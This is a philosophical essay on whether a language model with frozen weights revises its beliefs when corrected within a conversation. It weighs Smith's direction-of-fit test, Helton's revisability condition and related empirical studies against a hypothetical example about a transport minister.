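# Does a language model change its mind if the change ends with the conversation?

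## What happens when a language model is corrected in a conversation?

A large language model is a computer system that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a user corrects a chatbot and supports the correction with good evidence, the chatbot will often drop its old answer and work from the new one for the rest of the conversation. The old answer comes back in a new conversation. Whether the model changed its mind during the first conversation depends partly on what the evidence changes inside the model, and partly on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about.

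### Weights, context and activations

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how training sets these weights. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over a collection of text that often contains trillions of words. A second phase adjusts the same weights using sample conversations and human rankings of replies, until the model answers questions instead of merely continuing text. Nobody enters facts by hand; according to *Parametric memory and context*, a tutorial from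 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the facts a model can recite are a by-product of learning to predict text.

A language model's weights normally stay the same after training ends. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes an Anthropic engineer as saying that the tens of thousands of servers running Claude 3 each loaded the same file, which "never changes and is immutable once loaded". Some companies' terms let them use customers' conversations to improve their models, but they do this through further training, which produces a new version and leaves the one that held the conversation unchanged.

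A reply also depends on the context, which is all the text the model can take into account at once. This includes the conversation so far, with the model's own replies, and any document the user has pasted in. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. A chat has continuity because the earlier messages are sent again with each new one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", and that they can build a conversation of many turns this way.

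To compute a reply, the software first turns each token of the context into a list of numbers. The network recomputes these lists layer by layer, and a mechanism called attention lets the list for one token draw on information from others, so that the list for "it" can come to carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. The last layer yields a probability for each possible next token,

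$$P_W(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1}),$$

where $W$ stands for the weights and the tokens to the right of the bar are the context. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the context and runs the network again. The temporary numbers that arise along the way are the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, contrast them, as states of one particular computation, with the more permanent weights that encode what the model has learned. Nothing in this procedure writes back to $W$.

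Still, the context can change the model's responses a great deal. In-context learning is a change in a model's responses caused by material in its context, while its weights stay the same. The standard demonstration uses a few worked examples. A model that is given the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then asked for Marie Curie's will often do better than it would without the examples. Goldstein and Levinstein use the term broadly enough to include a model's response to being corrected.

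There is a sense in which the context acts like a change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the transformer block, the repeating unit of these networks, which consists of an attention layer followed by a small network with weights $W$. In its simplest form their result is

$$T_W(C, x) = T_{W + \Delta_x W}(x).$$

On the left, the block processes the token $x$ together with the context $C$. On the right, it processes $x$ alone, with slightly different weights, and gives exactly the same output. The hardware only carries out the computation on the left. It never computes or stores the equivalent weight change $\Delta_x W$, which differs from token to token, so no edited model remains when the conversation ends.

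### The running example

In a hypothetical example, a country's transport minister is A when a developer gathers the text for training. B takes over after the training cutoff, the date at which that text ends.

| Time | What is in the context | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | A question about who the minister is | Names A, as the weights dispose it to do in any fresh conversation |
| t1 | The same, plus a reliable report, pasted in by the user, that B has replaced A | Processes the report |
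| t2 | The same, plus the user's further requests | Names B, drafts a letter to B, and concludes that an invitation meant for the minister should no longer go to A |
| t3 | A new conversation with the same question and no report | Names A again |

The weights are identical in all four rows. Between t1 and t3, the model changes its answer and the reasoning and action that go with it. This is a context-bound revision, which lasts only while the evidence is in the context. The tendency to name A is a weight-level disposition, meaning that the model has it across fresh contexts because of its weights.

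The last row may not hold for real products. Some assistants carry notes from one conversation into the next, and OpenAI offers developers search tools that fetch current information during a conversation. Both put text into the context, so a model with either might name B at t3 even though its weights haven't changed. The example assumes that both are switched off.

### Belief

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case, which needn't involve deep conviction or thinking about the matter at the time. Some hold that a belief is a disposition, a tendency to do certain things in certain circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists some of these tendencies: to assent to the claim believed, to be surprised if it turns out false, to accept what follows from it, and to rely on it in carrying out plans. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert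 Stalnaker's version. Roughly, you believe that P if you tend to act in ways that would get you what you want if P and your other beliefs were true. Someone who wants a permit from the minister and believes that the minister is B will therefore tend to write to B. Other philosophers, called representationalists, hold that a believer must also have an internal representation of the claim that plays the right part in reasoning and action. The running example uses assertion, inference and action because both camps expect a believer to have these dispositions.

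Philosophers also separate standing beliefs from occurrent ones. The encyclopedia's example is Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has the belief occurrently on the rare occasions when it crosses his mind, and only as a standing belief the rest of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein apply the distinction to language models, with standing representations stored in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. The distinction fits a little awkwardly at t2. Between two of the user's messages the model may be computing nothing, so it would have no occurrent belief, yet it would still answer B if asked about the minister. That readiness seems to differ from a standing belief only in where it is stored and how long it lasts.

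Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so if you believe that P when P is false, you have made a mistake. If you want P to be true and it isn't, the world doesn't match your desire, but you haven't made that kind of mistake. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, places this contrast within the "Humean" picture of motivation, which strictly divides beliefs from desires and holds that a belief moves nobody to act without a separate desire. Michael Smith, whom Law names as that picture's most prominent contemporary defender, proposed that we can tell the two apart because a belief tends to disappear when its holder meets contrary evidence, while a desire tends to endure.

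Whether language models have beliefs at all is disputed. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that a model trained only to predict text has none. Even if its internal states represent the world, the standard for those states is how well they predict text, not whether they are true. They compare this to imagining. If I imagine that I am head chef at a French restaurant, being false doesn't make the thought defective. They allow that further training for truthfulness can make truth the standard and so give the model beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for internal representations is strong, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs require. The question about the minister arises for anyone who grants that a model might have beliefs, or something close enough to them.

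### Two verdicts

On the first verdict, the model changed its mind at t1 and later lost the change. It had good evidence, stopped treating A as the minister, and reasoned and acted accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein hold this view. They write that models "update their beliefs within a given inference cycle", even though the updates do not carry over to other cycles. They add that people forget some of their beliefs too.

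On the second verdict, the model never changed its mind. The relevant state is its weight-level disposition to name A, which was the same at t3 as at t0. The pasted report changed the input, and the model responded as its weights had disposed it to all along. Hofweber and colleagues come closest to this position. They name further training and direct editing as ways to change a model's beliefs. They also deny that the usual rule for revising beliefs on new evidence applies to present models, since it is unclear what would count as evidence for such a model. But they do not discuss corrections made in a conversation, so the second verdict extends their view.

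Neither verdict disputes anything in the timeline. Their disagreement shows up in how one would measure the model's confidence. Hofweber and colleagues propose to measure a model's credence in a claim $p$, meaning how strongly it believes $p$, by asking "Is it the case that $p$?" and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of answers that assent, and $ds(p)$ is the total probability of answers that dissent. If assent gets 0.72, dissent 0.08 and evasive answers the remaining 0.20, the credence is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. Under this definition, the probabilities depend on the question alone, so the model's credence that A is the minister is the same at t3 as at t0, whatever happens at t1. If the report is put in front of the question, the same formula will give a much lower number.

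*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief shift as a change in the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, from $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$ with an empty context to $p(y \mid x, c)$ after a context $c$ has built up. Someone who thinks the model has changed its mind will treat $c$ as part of the believer's state, while someone who thinks it hasn't will treat $c$ as outside input. They therefore disagree partly about what has the belief: the weights, the conversation, or the character that the model presents to the user.

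Whether a change that ends with the conversation counts as a change of mind affects how to interpret experiments on belief change, because they nearly always present evidence in the model's context. A researcher who wants to sort a model's states into beliefs and desires by whether they change in response to evidence has to give the model that evidence in some way. Geng and colleagues asked models for their positions, let them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After debates on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had shifted 54.7% of its stated positions, and 40.6% of its choices when the test was an action instead of a statement. Grok 4 shifted 27.2% of its stated political positions after long reading. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) also presents evidence in context to test whether models revise probabilities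 as the theorem requires.

Newer work makes finer measurements, but still within a single context. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infers a degree of belief from a model's outputs and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions are good enough for highly capable models that Smolin finds it useful to describe them as having beliefs. The same method can track a belief while one instance of a model reasons. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates what a model currently predicts from how much weight that prediction carries, measured in new observations. An ideal observer would form the same belief from a record of 64 observations as from a summary of their counts. When the model first wrote the counts into its context, the 64 observations carried the weight of 58 to 67 in either form, which is close to the ideal.

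If the first verdict is right, results like these are direct evidence about how a model's beliefs respond to evidence. If the second is right, they show how a fixed state responds to different inputs, and the disposition to name A did not change despite a reliable report to the contrary. By Smith's test, we would expect a desire to persist in this way.

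## What does it mean for a belief to tend to go out of existence?

The disposition to name A persists, and whether that counts against its being a belief depends on how strict Smith's test is. The wording of the test allows at least three readings.

### Smith's formula and its purpose

The idea behind the test comes from a story by Elizabeth Anscombe, which *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) retells. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases differ from the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if they differ from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Direction of fit extends this contrast to beliefs, which are like the record, and desires, which are more like the list. But direction of fit is only a metaphor, so it is hard to base an argument on it.

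Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, instead distinguished beliefs from desires by their counterfactual dependence, meaning what would happen to each state if its holder perceived that a claim $p$ was false. A belief that $p$ "tends to go out of existence in the presence of" such a perception, while a desire that $p$ "tends to endure" and disposes the person to make $p$ true.

In 1987 Smith wrote "a perception that not p", as Bromwich (2009) quotes him in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*. In his book *The Moral Problem* (1994), he changed this to "a perception with the content that not p". Sobel and Copp explain why Smith needs the longer phrase. If you perceive that the road is wet, you already believe that it is wet, so the first version would define belief in terms of belief. The road can look wet to a driver who knows that the puddle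 is a mirage. That driver has a perception with the content that the road is wet but doesn't believe that it is.

Smith used the formula in an argument about motivation, which held that having a reason that moves you to act means having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, which is a desire. An opponent might reply that a moral belief could have both directions of fit. Smith called this "plain incoherent", because the state would tend both to vanish and to endure when the person perceived that not $p$. Bromwich answers that the two directions could attach to different claims. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would drop the belief on meeting a decisive reason against it, but the belief also disposes that person to be faithful, which is different from being disposed to make adultery wrong.

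Whoever is right about that, the argument depends only on a contrast at the time of the perception. Whether a belief comes back a week later made no difference to Smith, so it isn't surprising that his formula leaves this open. He also offered it "very roughly", as one part of the difference between the two states. He didn't mean it to settle cases like the running example, and anyone who uses it for that has to decide how to read it.

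### Three readings

Three phrases matter: "tends", "in the presence of" and "go out of existence".

When Smith says that a belief "tends" to go out of existence, this must mean that every belief has that disposition, though something may stop it from showing. Similarly, sugar is soluble even if a particular lump fails to dissolve because the water is already saturated. Law points out that if only most beliefs had the disposition, something else would have to make the rest count as beliefs.

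"In the presence of" ties the change to the time of the perception. We hardly notice this restriction in people, because memory preserves the change. A driver who sees that the road is wet doesn't go back to thinking it's dry when she looks away. In a language model, the change depends on the text staying in the context, and the firmness of the new answer seems to depend on that too. *Same Answer, Different Future* gave models evidence about a biased coin in several forms, each followed by new tosses. It concludes that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover the weight of that evidence by re-reading the text. The paper also set answers by "steering", altering the activations directly, so that no text supported the answer. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses undid the steered answer, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in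 place.

For a belief to go out of existence, it must be lost, not just stop showing. Bromwich illustrates the general point with a glass that survives a fall onto foam but is still fragile. The foam prevents the fragility from showing, which philosophers call masking. A masked belief would still exist, however little it affected what its holder said or did.

The first two readings differ over time, and a little notation makes the difference plain. Let $E(t)$ mean that evidence against $p$ is present at time $t$, and let $B(t)$ mean that the subject believes $p$ at $t$. Reading the arrow as "tends to bring it about that", the weaker demand is

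$$E(t) \rightarrow \neg B(t),$$

and the stronger one is

$$E(t) \rightarrow \neg B(t') \quad \text{for every } t' \ge t \text{ until new evidence for } p \text{ arrives.}$$

On the third reading, $B(t)$ is false only if the state itself, and not just its effects, has gone.

| Reading | What a belief that A is the minister must tend to do | What happens in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
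| Dependence while the evidence is present | Be absent as long as the report is in the context | At t2 the model names B, and reasons and acts accordingly | The state passes, and the model changed its mind at t1 |
| Loss that outlasts the evidence | Stay absent until there is new evidence for A | At t3 the model names A again, with no new evidence | The state fails |
| Loss of the state, not just of its effects | Cease to exist | The weights are the same from t0 to t3 | The state fails if it is a disposition in the weights, and passes if it is the readiness to answer "A" in that conversation |

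The model fits the first reading fairly well. "Counterfactual dependence" suggests two conditionals. If the perception is present, the belief is absent, and if the perception is absent, the belief is present. Row t3 matches the second conditional. A person's beliefs fit that conditional less well, because people remember the report after they have put it down.

The second reading has the least support in Smith's words, which don't cover what happens after the perception. The phrase "go out of existence" doesn't support it either. Things that have gone out of existence don't usually come back, but a new thing of the same sort can appear. If the weights produce the answer "A" afresh in each conversation, the state at t3 could be a second belief with the same content, and the first would still have ended at t1. The second reading is right that it would seem odd if somebody's old opinion always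 returned on the hour, but that oddity needs a separate argument, which Smith's formula doesn't supply.

The third reading has support in the text, and it should worry anyone who thinks the model changed its mind. But we can't apply it until we decide which of the model's states is the belief. If the belief is a disposition stored in the model's weights, reading the report had no tendency to destroy it, because no single conversation can remove such a disposition. If the belief is the model's readiness to give a certain answer in the current conversation, it existed at t0 and was gone by t2.

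The new state, which makes the model name B, also goes out of existence when the conversation ends, even though no evidence against B has turned up. This doesn't count against the state under Smith's test, which concerns what happens to a belief when its holder meets contrary evidence. The test allows beliefs to end in other ways, as they do when people forget.

Failing the test doesn't make the disposition to name A a desire, either. On Smith's account, a desire also moves its holder to bring about what is desired, and the model makes no attempt to get A reappointed. A state that persists against the evidence without moving its holder to change anything is neither a belief nor a desire on this account.

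### Can text in a context play the part of a perception?

All this assumes that the pasted report can stand in for a perception. Smith's test requires a perception or something like it because, as Sobel and Copp observe, contrary facts don't reliably affect what people believe unless people take them in. B's appointment, for example, changed nothing in a model whose training had already ended.

The activations that the model computes from the report's tokens are a better candidate for the perception than the tokens themselves, which are no more a state of the model than print is a state of the reader. The activations belong to the model, arise from the report, and can carry the information that B is the minister. But a state can carry information without being a belief. Hofweber and colleagues make this point with animal tracks in snow, which carry information about wildlife although the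 snow has no knowledge of it. The distinction is useful here because Smith needs a state that represents $p$ as false without already being the belief that $p$ is false.

If the test requires a perception of the thing itself, and the report doesn't count because it is only testimony, then the test doesn't apply to most human beliefs about ministers either, since someone who learns about B from a newspaper sees only ink on paper.

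*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) raises a more serious objection. It argues that having a belief about the shared world requires a general ability to update beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world. Someone who looks up whether Burundi is south of Rwanda has that ability. A bare language model is a sequence predictor with no access to the world, and adding a reference website helps only if we are talking about the larger system rather than the model alone. If this is right, the model in the example has no belief about the minister at t0, so it has nothing to revise at t1. The objection is much weaker for a system that combines a model with a search tool. The case is less clear when the user fetches the report, which comes from the world and reflects B's appointment, but which the model had no part in finding and can't check.

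For the report to work as a perception in Smith's sense, the model should also respond less to a report that it has reason to distrust, roughly as the driver ignores the mirage. The forum post *Direction of fit* describes base models, which have had only the first phase of training, as a "mirror" to the text they see. A system like that would fit its states to a false report as readily as to a true one, so they would match the world only by luck.

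The form of the text also affects a model's answers in a way that it shouldn't for an ideal reasoner. *Same Answer, Different Future* compared a record of coin tosses, which is something like seeing the outcomes, with statements about the coin. It measured each effect as a slope, where 1 means that the model's answer follows the evidence exactly and 0 means that the evidence has no effect. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue the sequence, its slope was 0.74 for a record of 64 tosses and 0.01 for a probability stated by a source. The pattern reversed when the question was how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. The three smallest models had slopes of 0.5 to 1.0 for statements, with one exception, and slopes of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32 for the record. Some larger models followed the record much more closely on this question, with slopes of up to 0.97.

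So in a small model, the same text can replace an answer under one question and barely affect it under another. The minister example is a favourable case because the evidence is a statement and the user asks for an explicit answer. The model's answer of "B" is therefore weaker evidence that the old state has gone than the same answer from a person would be.

### Stubborn beliefs and yielding desires

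Sobel and Copp argue that the test gives the wrong results even for people. Fred is sure that it won't rain. He sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain, but he stays sure. Jim is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance tends to change that. By Smith's test, it seems, neither of them has a belief. Sue, on the other hand, has a desire that disappears the way a belief is supposed to. She wants the 49ers football team to win, but stops wanting it when she sees that they are losing. Law adds a real case from the economist Amartya Sen, who found that Indian women rated their health higher than the men rated theirs, although it was no better. Sen suggests that the women had adapted to having less health care. On Law's reading, their desire for good health care had disappeared once they knew that they would not get it.

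Law rejects the reply that "tends" covers such cases. On that reply, Fred's belief is disposed to disappear but his confidence blocks the disposition, as saturated water stops sugar from dissolving. Law's counterexample is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A teacher who has just drawn and measured the lines sees them as unequal but still believes they are equal. Law sees no reason to think that this belief has even a blocked tendency to disappear. Sobel and Copp say the same about the experienced driver who sees a mirage.

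I find the illusion less decisive than Law does. A teacher who had not measured the lines would give up the belief at once, so the measurement might be blocking the tendency.

 

If this reply lets us attribute a blocked tendency to any stubborn state, we can also attribute one to the disposition to name A, and the test no longer excludes anything. A reasonable limit is to attribute a blocked tendency only when we can say what blocks it and what would happen without the obstacle. The sugar meets this condition because it would dissolve in fresh water. The weights don't, because they stay unchanged only for lack of a process connecting them to reading the report, and a missing process isn't an obstacle we could remove. So Fred's belief may pass the test because of the word "tends", but the weight-level disposition still fails it.

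Sobel and Copp think the cases point to a deeper problem, a dilemma about the perception. If the perception is or involves a belief that not $p$, the account is circular. If it is a mere appearance, the subject may dismiss it, and then it has no tendency to drive out the belief that $p$. Requiring the subject to take the perception as evidence that not $p$ makes the account circular again, because judging that something counts in favour of a claim is itself a belief.

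The same problem arises for the pasted report. It displaces the old answer only if the model treats the report as credible, which already looks like believing something about it. Smith's test therefore can't show that a language model has beliefs without assuming that it has some. Someone who grants that assumption can still use the test to check whether a particular state is a belief.

### Norms instead of tendencies

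Some philosophers would rather say how beliefs ought to behave than how they tend to. Lloyd Humberstone, in "Direction of Fit" (1992), located the difference in intentions that people have about their own states. In his notation, with $B$ for believing, $W$ for wanting and the stroke for "given that", these are

$$\text{Intend}(\neg Bp \,/\, \neg p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Intend}(p \,/\, Wp).$$

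On one account, a believer intends not to believe $p$ if $p$ is false, and someone with a desire intends that $p$ come about, given that they want it. The claim about desire has trouble with unwelcome desires, since a person can want a cigarette without intending to smoke one. The account also explains belief in terms of intention, which is itself a state that the world is supposed to fit. It is demanding when applied to a language model, which would need intentions about its own beliefs.

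Alex Gregory's account has no such requirement. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's "unashamedly normative" formula for desire: when $P$ is not the case, a desire that $P$ gives you a "subjective reason" to bring it about. Gregory's later chapter, *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, describes belief's direction of fit as a kind of sensitivity to evidence, in which the state ought to fit certain facts. One state can have both directions, and Gregory thinks desires do, because wanting to do something is believing you have a reason to do it. This makes yielding desires easier to understand, such as when someone who wants to vote Conservative stops wanting to after being shown there is no good reason for it.

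Norms of this kind don't apply to every state that represents the world, as the case of the imagined head chef showed. In *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, Archer attributes this to a state's aim rather than its direction of fit. Assuming and fantasising have the same direction of fit as belief and can be used in valid inferences, but they don't aim at truth, so their being false isn't by itself a reason to revise them.

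On a norm-based account, whether it matters how long a revision lasts depends on the norm. If a belief ought to fit the facts, the model is in error at t0, right at t2 and in error again at t3, so a longer revision would be better. Law prefers a norm of evidence, by which a belief ought to go out of existence when its holder has a contrary perception and no independent reason to doubt it. The model meets that norm at t2. At t3 nothing in the context counts against A, so the model is no more at fault than it was at t0, unless losing the evidence is itself a fault. Humberstone's intention has no time limit, so anyone who had it would regard the return to A as a failure.

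But none of these failures would show that the state at t3 isn't a belief, because a belief that breaks the norms for beliefs is still a belief, just a bad one. So on a norm-based account, how long a revision lasts affects how well the model manages its beliefs, but doesn't directly affect whether it has them. It could matter indirectly if a norm applies only to states that can comply with it, which is close to the thought behind Grace Helton's view that beliefs must be revisable.

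Sobel and Copp accept that beliefs and desires answer to different norms, but think that some non-normative difference between the two states must explain why. On their view, beliefs ought to track the world because of what beliefs are already like, just as murder is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killing. They suspect that the difference lies in a broad set of roles, including the inferences that each state supports. If they are right, how long a state lasts could be one of the facts that make it a belief, and an appeal to norms wouldn't settle whether duration matters in this way.

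## Can a system with fixed weights revise a belief at all?

Grace Helton sets a weaker condition on belief than Smith does. Smith's test concerns what a belief tends to do when its holder meets contrary evidence, while Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, requires only that the holder be able to revise it. Psychologists have found that people often resist changing their views, and those views can still be beliefs, but Helton argues that a state someone cannot revise at all is not a belief. A language model's weights stay the same whatever a user tells it, so even this weaker condition might seem to rule out beliefs in language models.

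### Helton's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion, slightly shortened here:

1. Someone who believes that $p$, and has strong evidence against $p$ that nothing else defeats, has a rational obligation to revise the belief.
2. Someone who has a rational obligation to revise a state is able to revise it, using psychological mechanisms and skills that they already have.
3. So someone who believes that $p$, and has such evidence, is able to revise the belief using those mechanisms and skills.

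If a person has the relevant evidence but can't revise a mental state in response, that state must be something other than a belief, such as a supposition, a pretence or a thought the person merely entertains.

Other obligations can outweigh the one in the first premise without removing it. A parent who sees footage of their child shoplifting ought rationally to revise their belief in the child's innocence, even if the parent ought morally to trust the child. One objection is that we can't have obligations about beliefs, because we don't choose them. Helton replies that we ought to feel remorse when we hurt a friend, and that the friend may fairly blame us if we don't, although probably no one can feel remorse at will. Failing to revise a belief reflects how much we care about the truth, just as a lack of remorse reflects how much we care about other people.

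Helton supports the second premise with cases. A fluent reader of Mandarin might be obliged to correct a belief that a Mandarin text contradicts, but someone who can't read Mandarin isn't, even if they could take a course. That could be because they lack the evidence, so Helton adds someone halfway through a long proof who has everything needed to reach the conclusion but is already at the limit of their mental capacity. That person isn't obliged to reach it either. Only mechanisms and skills limit the obligation in this way. If fondness for a friend is all that stops you from accepting that the friend is a thief, you still ought to accept it.

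Sheryl, an imaginary woman, once learned on excellent evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then left her unable to revise this one view. She sees flyers announcing a move to Sundays, and even visits the market on a Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday. Helton's view has the surprising consequence that she doesn't believe the market is on Fridays, even though she sincerely says that it is, acts on it and draws conclusions from it. The running example uses these same signs to measure the model's beliefs. Helton replies that states other than beliefs can do all this. Suppositions support inferences, pretences guide action, and a teenager in the novel *Uncle Vampire* sincerely maintains and lives by a fantasy that helps her cope with abuse. Helton doesn't think that these cases settle the matter, so the verdict on Sheryl depends mainly on the two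 premises. Someone who is surer that Sheryl has a belief than that "ought" implies "can" could reasonably reject the second premise.

Revising a state can mean weakening, suspending or eliminating it. The subject must do the revising, though not necessarily on purpose, much as we recognise a relative's voice without deciding to. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for belief, and it applies to both standing and occurrent beliefs. Helton's 2015 draft, *The Revisability View of Belief*, explicitly extends it to machines and says that we should hold a machine's own typical mechanisms fixed when we ask what it can revise. According to the draft, a rational revision must also respond to evidence, go in the right direction and come about in a suitable way. You wouldn't be revising your disbelief in aliens rationally if you read that the government had captured one, fell off your chair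 in shock and lost the disbelief because you hit your head.

### What stays fixed when the weights are frozen

A sceptic would argue that a model can no longer revise anything once training ends, because its weights stop changing, and so by Helton's argument it has no beliefs.

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Dwarkesh Patel that nothing surprises a language model in any meaningful sense. When something unexpected happens, he said, "they will not change". Patel answered that models do change course in context, as when a model working on a maths problem writes that its approach is wrong and starts again. When the host of another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, mentioned assistants' memories and in-context learning, Sutton replied,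 "Their weights never change."

In a note to their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein answer the sceptical argument much as Patel answered Sutton, by pointing to in-context learning. Their comparison with human forgetting is part of this answer, but its strength depends on how long a belief has to last.

Helton's wording supports this reply. To find out whether a subject can revise a state, we hold the subject's mechanisms and skills fixed and ask whether the state could change. A language model's skill at reading and using a report depends on its weights, so the condition requires us to hold the weights fixed. The model's answer about the minister still changes when we do.

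But the weights also store the tendency to name A. Helton wouldn't count this tendency, or the belief that it is raining, as a mechanism or a skill. The tendency should be able to change while the mechanisms stay the same, but both are fixed while the model is in use. Retraining doesn't help because it would give the model a new ability, as the Mandarin course would give the person one. Helton also requires the subject to do the revising, but engineers do the retraining.

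However, the sceptic's first premise applies to the model only if the model has evidence against A, and it has that evidence only because the report is in its context. If the context counts when we ask what evidence the model has, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count when we ask how the model responded. The sceptic could say instead that the believer is the weights alone, which the report never reaches. But this believer can never have evidence against A while the model is in use, so Helton's condition no longer excludes the state. Helton allows views that no evidence could count against, such as the view that nothing is both round and square, because their holders never fail to revise them when they should. Helton can hardly have meant to let in a state because its holder is cut off from all evidence, but the sceptic would need to amend the condition to exclude it.

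Sutton's complaint isn't only about fixed weights. When Patel suggested that a model predicts the next token and updates on the surprise, Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. This is a fair description of a model that only continues text. It fits less well with the coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, which test their code and try something else when a plan fails. A failed test is a response from the world. Sutton is right that the failure doesn't change the agent's weights and won't help it do better next time. But Helton's condition requires only the ability to revise a particular state, not lasting improvement.

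### Which states pass

Goldstein and Levinstein also offer a fallback for anyone who isn't persuaded that models can revise their standing beliefs. On this view, a model has occurrent beliefs, which change with the evidence, but no standing ones. Its weights instead hold "unchanging dispositional representations", which can guide action and inference but aren't subject to rational obligations.

If only a change in the weights would revise a weight-level state, Helton's condition implies that the state is not a belief. The condition applies to standing states too, so the disposition to name A has the same status as Sheryl's view about Fridays. The model's readiness to name A in this particular conversation meets the condition, because the report removes it. The new readiness to name B can also meet it, provided that a later message saying B had resigned would change the answer again.

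Helton's argument favours the context-bound states and excludes the weight-level ones, so it can't support the view that only dispositions in the weights can be beliefs. It also removes a reason for saying that the model never changed its mind. If the disposition to name A isn't a belief, the fact that it stayed the same from t0 to t3 doesn't show that the model kept a belief.

Under Helton's broad definition of revision, the weight-level state might still count as a belief. Suspending a state is enough to revise it, and Helton lists suspension separately in deference to Jane Friedman's argument that it differs from weakening or eliminating a belief. From t1 onwards, the model doesn't rely on A being the minister when it answers, reasons or writes letters. It stops because of evidence, using abilities it already had. Helton sets no minimum time for a revision to last, and at t3 the model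 no longer has the evidence, so it is no longer obliged to revise the state. On this reading, a model could have standing beliefs that it can suspend but never lose.

The same weights, however, serve many conversations at once. While the model drafts a letter to B for one user, it still names A as the minister when other users ask. A person who had suspended judgement about the minister wouldn't go on naming A to other people. The disposition has no effect in one conversation, but it is as strong as ever. We could say that the believer is the model as it operates in that conversation, and that this believer has suspended its view. But then the suspended state is the readiness to name A in that conversation, not the tendency to name A across fresh contexts, so the weight-level disposition still isn't the suspended belief.

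Another passage in Goldstein and Levinstein's paper, about agents that carry out long tasks with tools, fits poorly with their reply to the sceptic. They write that each session starts "from a blank slate", so an agent lacks the stable set of beliefs, built up over time, that we would expect of "a genuine believer". This passage appears only in the 2026 journal version, while the reply and the fallback were already in the 2024 preprint.

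The two passages don't strictly contradict each other. The reply is about whether a model can revise a belief. The later passage is about interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs if beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Such explanations would be more convincing if the beliefs were stable. The fallback supports the talk of a blank slate, since if nothing in the weights is a belief, each session starts with none. But the passages differ on how much the lack of lasting memory matters. In the reply it is no worse than human forgetting, whereas in the later passage it is a reason to doubt that the agent has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session might be a separate agent would ease the conflict.

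### Is the change a response to evidence?

Helton's first premise is awkward to apply to language models, because it isn't clear that they have rational obligations. Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, rejects the premise even for some animals, which have beliefs but can't sensibly be praised or blamed for how they revise those beliefs. Flores reaches a similar condition by asking what we use the concept of belief for. When we deal with other people, we want to know whether offering them evidence could change their attitude to a claim. On Flores's account, we use the concept of belief partly to pick out the attitudes that evidence could change.

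Flores requires that a belief come with a capacity to respond rationally to evidence, though other factors can block that capacity. Requiring that anyone could change the attitude at any time would be too strict, since many ordinary beliefs are hard to shift. It would be too weak to require only that change be possible, because a freak accident could make it so. Even clinical delusions meet Flores's requirement. Patients go to some trouble to avoid evidence against their delusions, which would be odd if the evidence had no effect on them, and many give up their delusions in cognitive behavioural therapy.

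This account suits a chatbot rather well, since a user who pastes in a report is offering it evidence. On Flores's test, an attitude isn't a belief if the subject could receive evidence in good conditions, with nothing blocking the capacity, and still not rationally update the attitude. The disposition to name A fails this test at t1. Flores suggests that completely rigid states may resemble the fixed assumptions built into perception, such as those about where light comes from. The comparison fits the disposition, which supplies an answer when the context doesn't provide a better one.

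Fixed weights determine the model's response to the report, but that response is rigid only if new evidence can't change it. Flores gives caterpillars as an example of rigid behaviour. They find food by climbing trees towards the light, and if someone puts a lamp at the bottom of the tree, they climb down and starve. A simple mechanism slows the legs on the side where more light enters the eye, and no new information changes what the caterpillar does. Bees, by contrast, seem to update a mental map of their surroundings when another bee's dance indicates where pollen is. Fixed rules may govern the bee too, but its view of where the pollen is can change with the evidence, and the model's answer about the minister resembles the bee's map in this respect.

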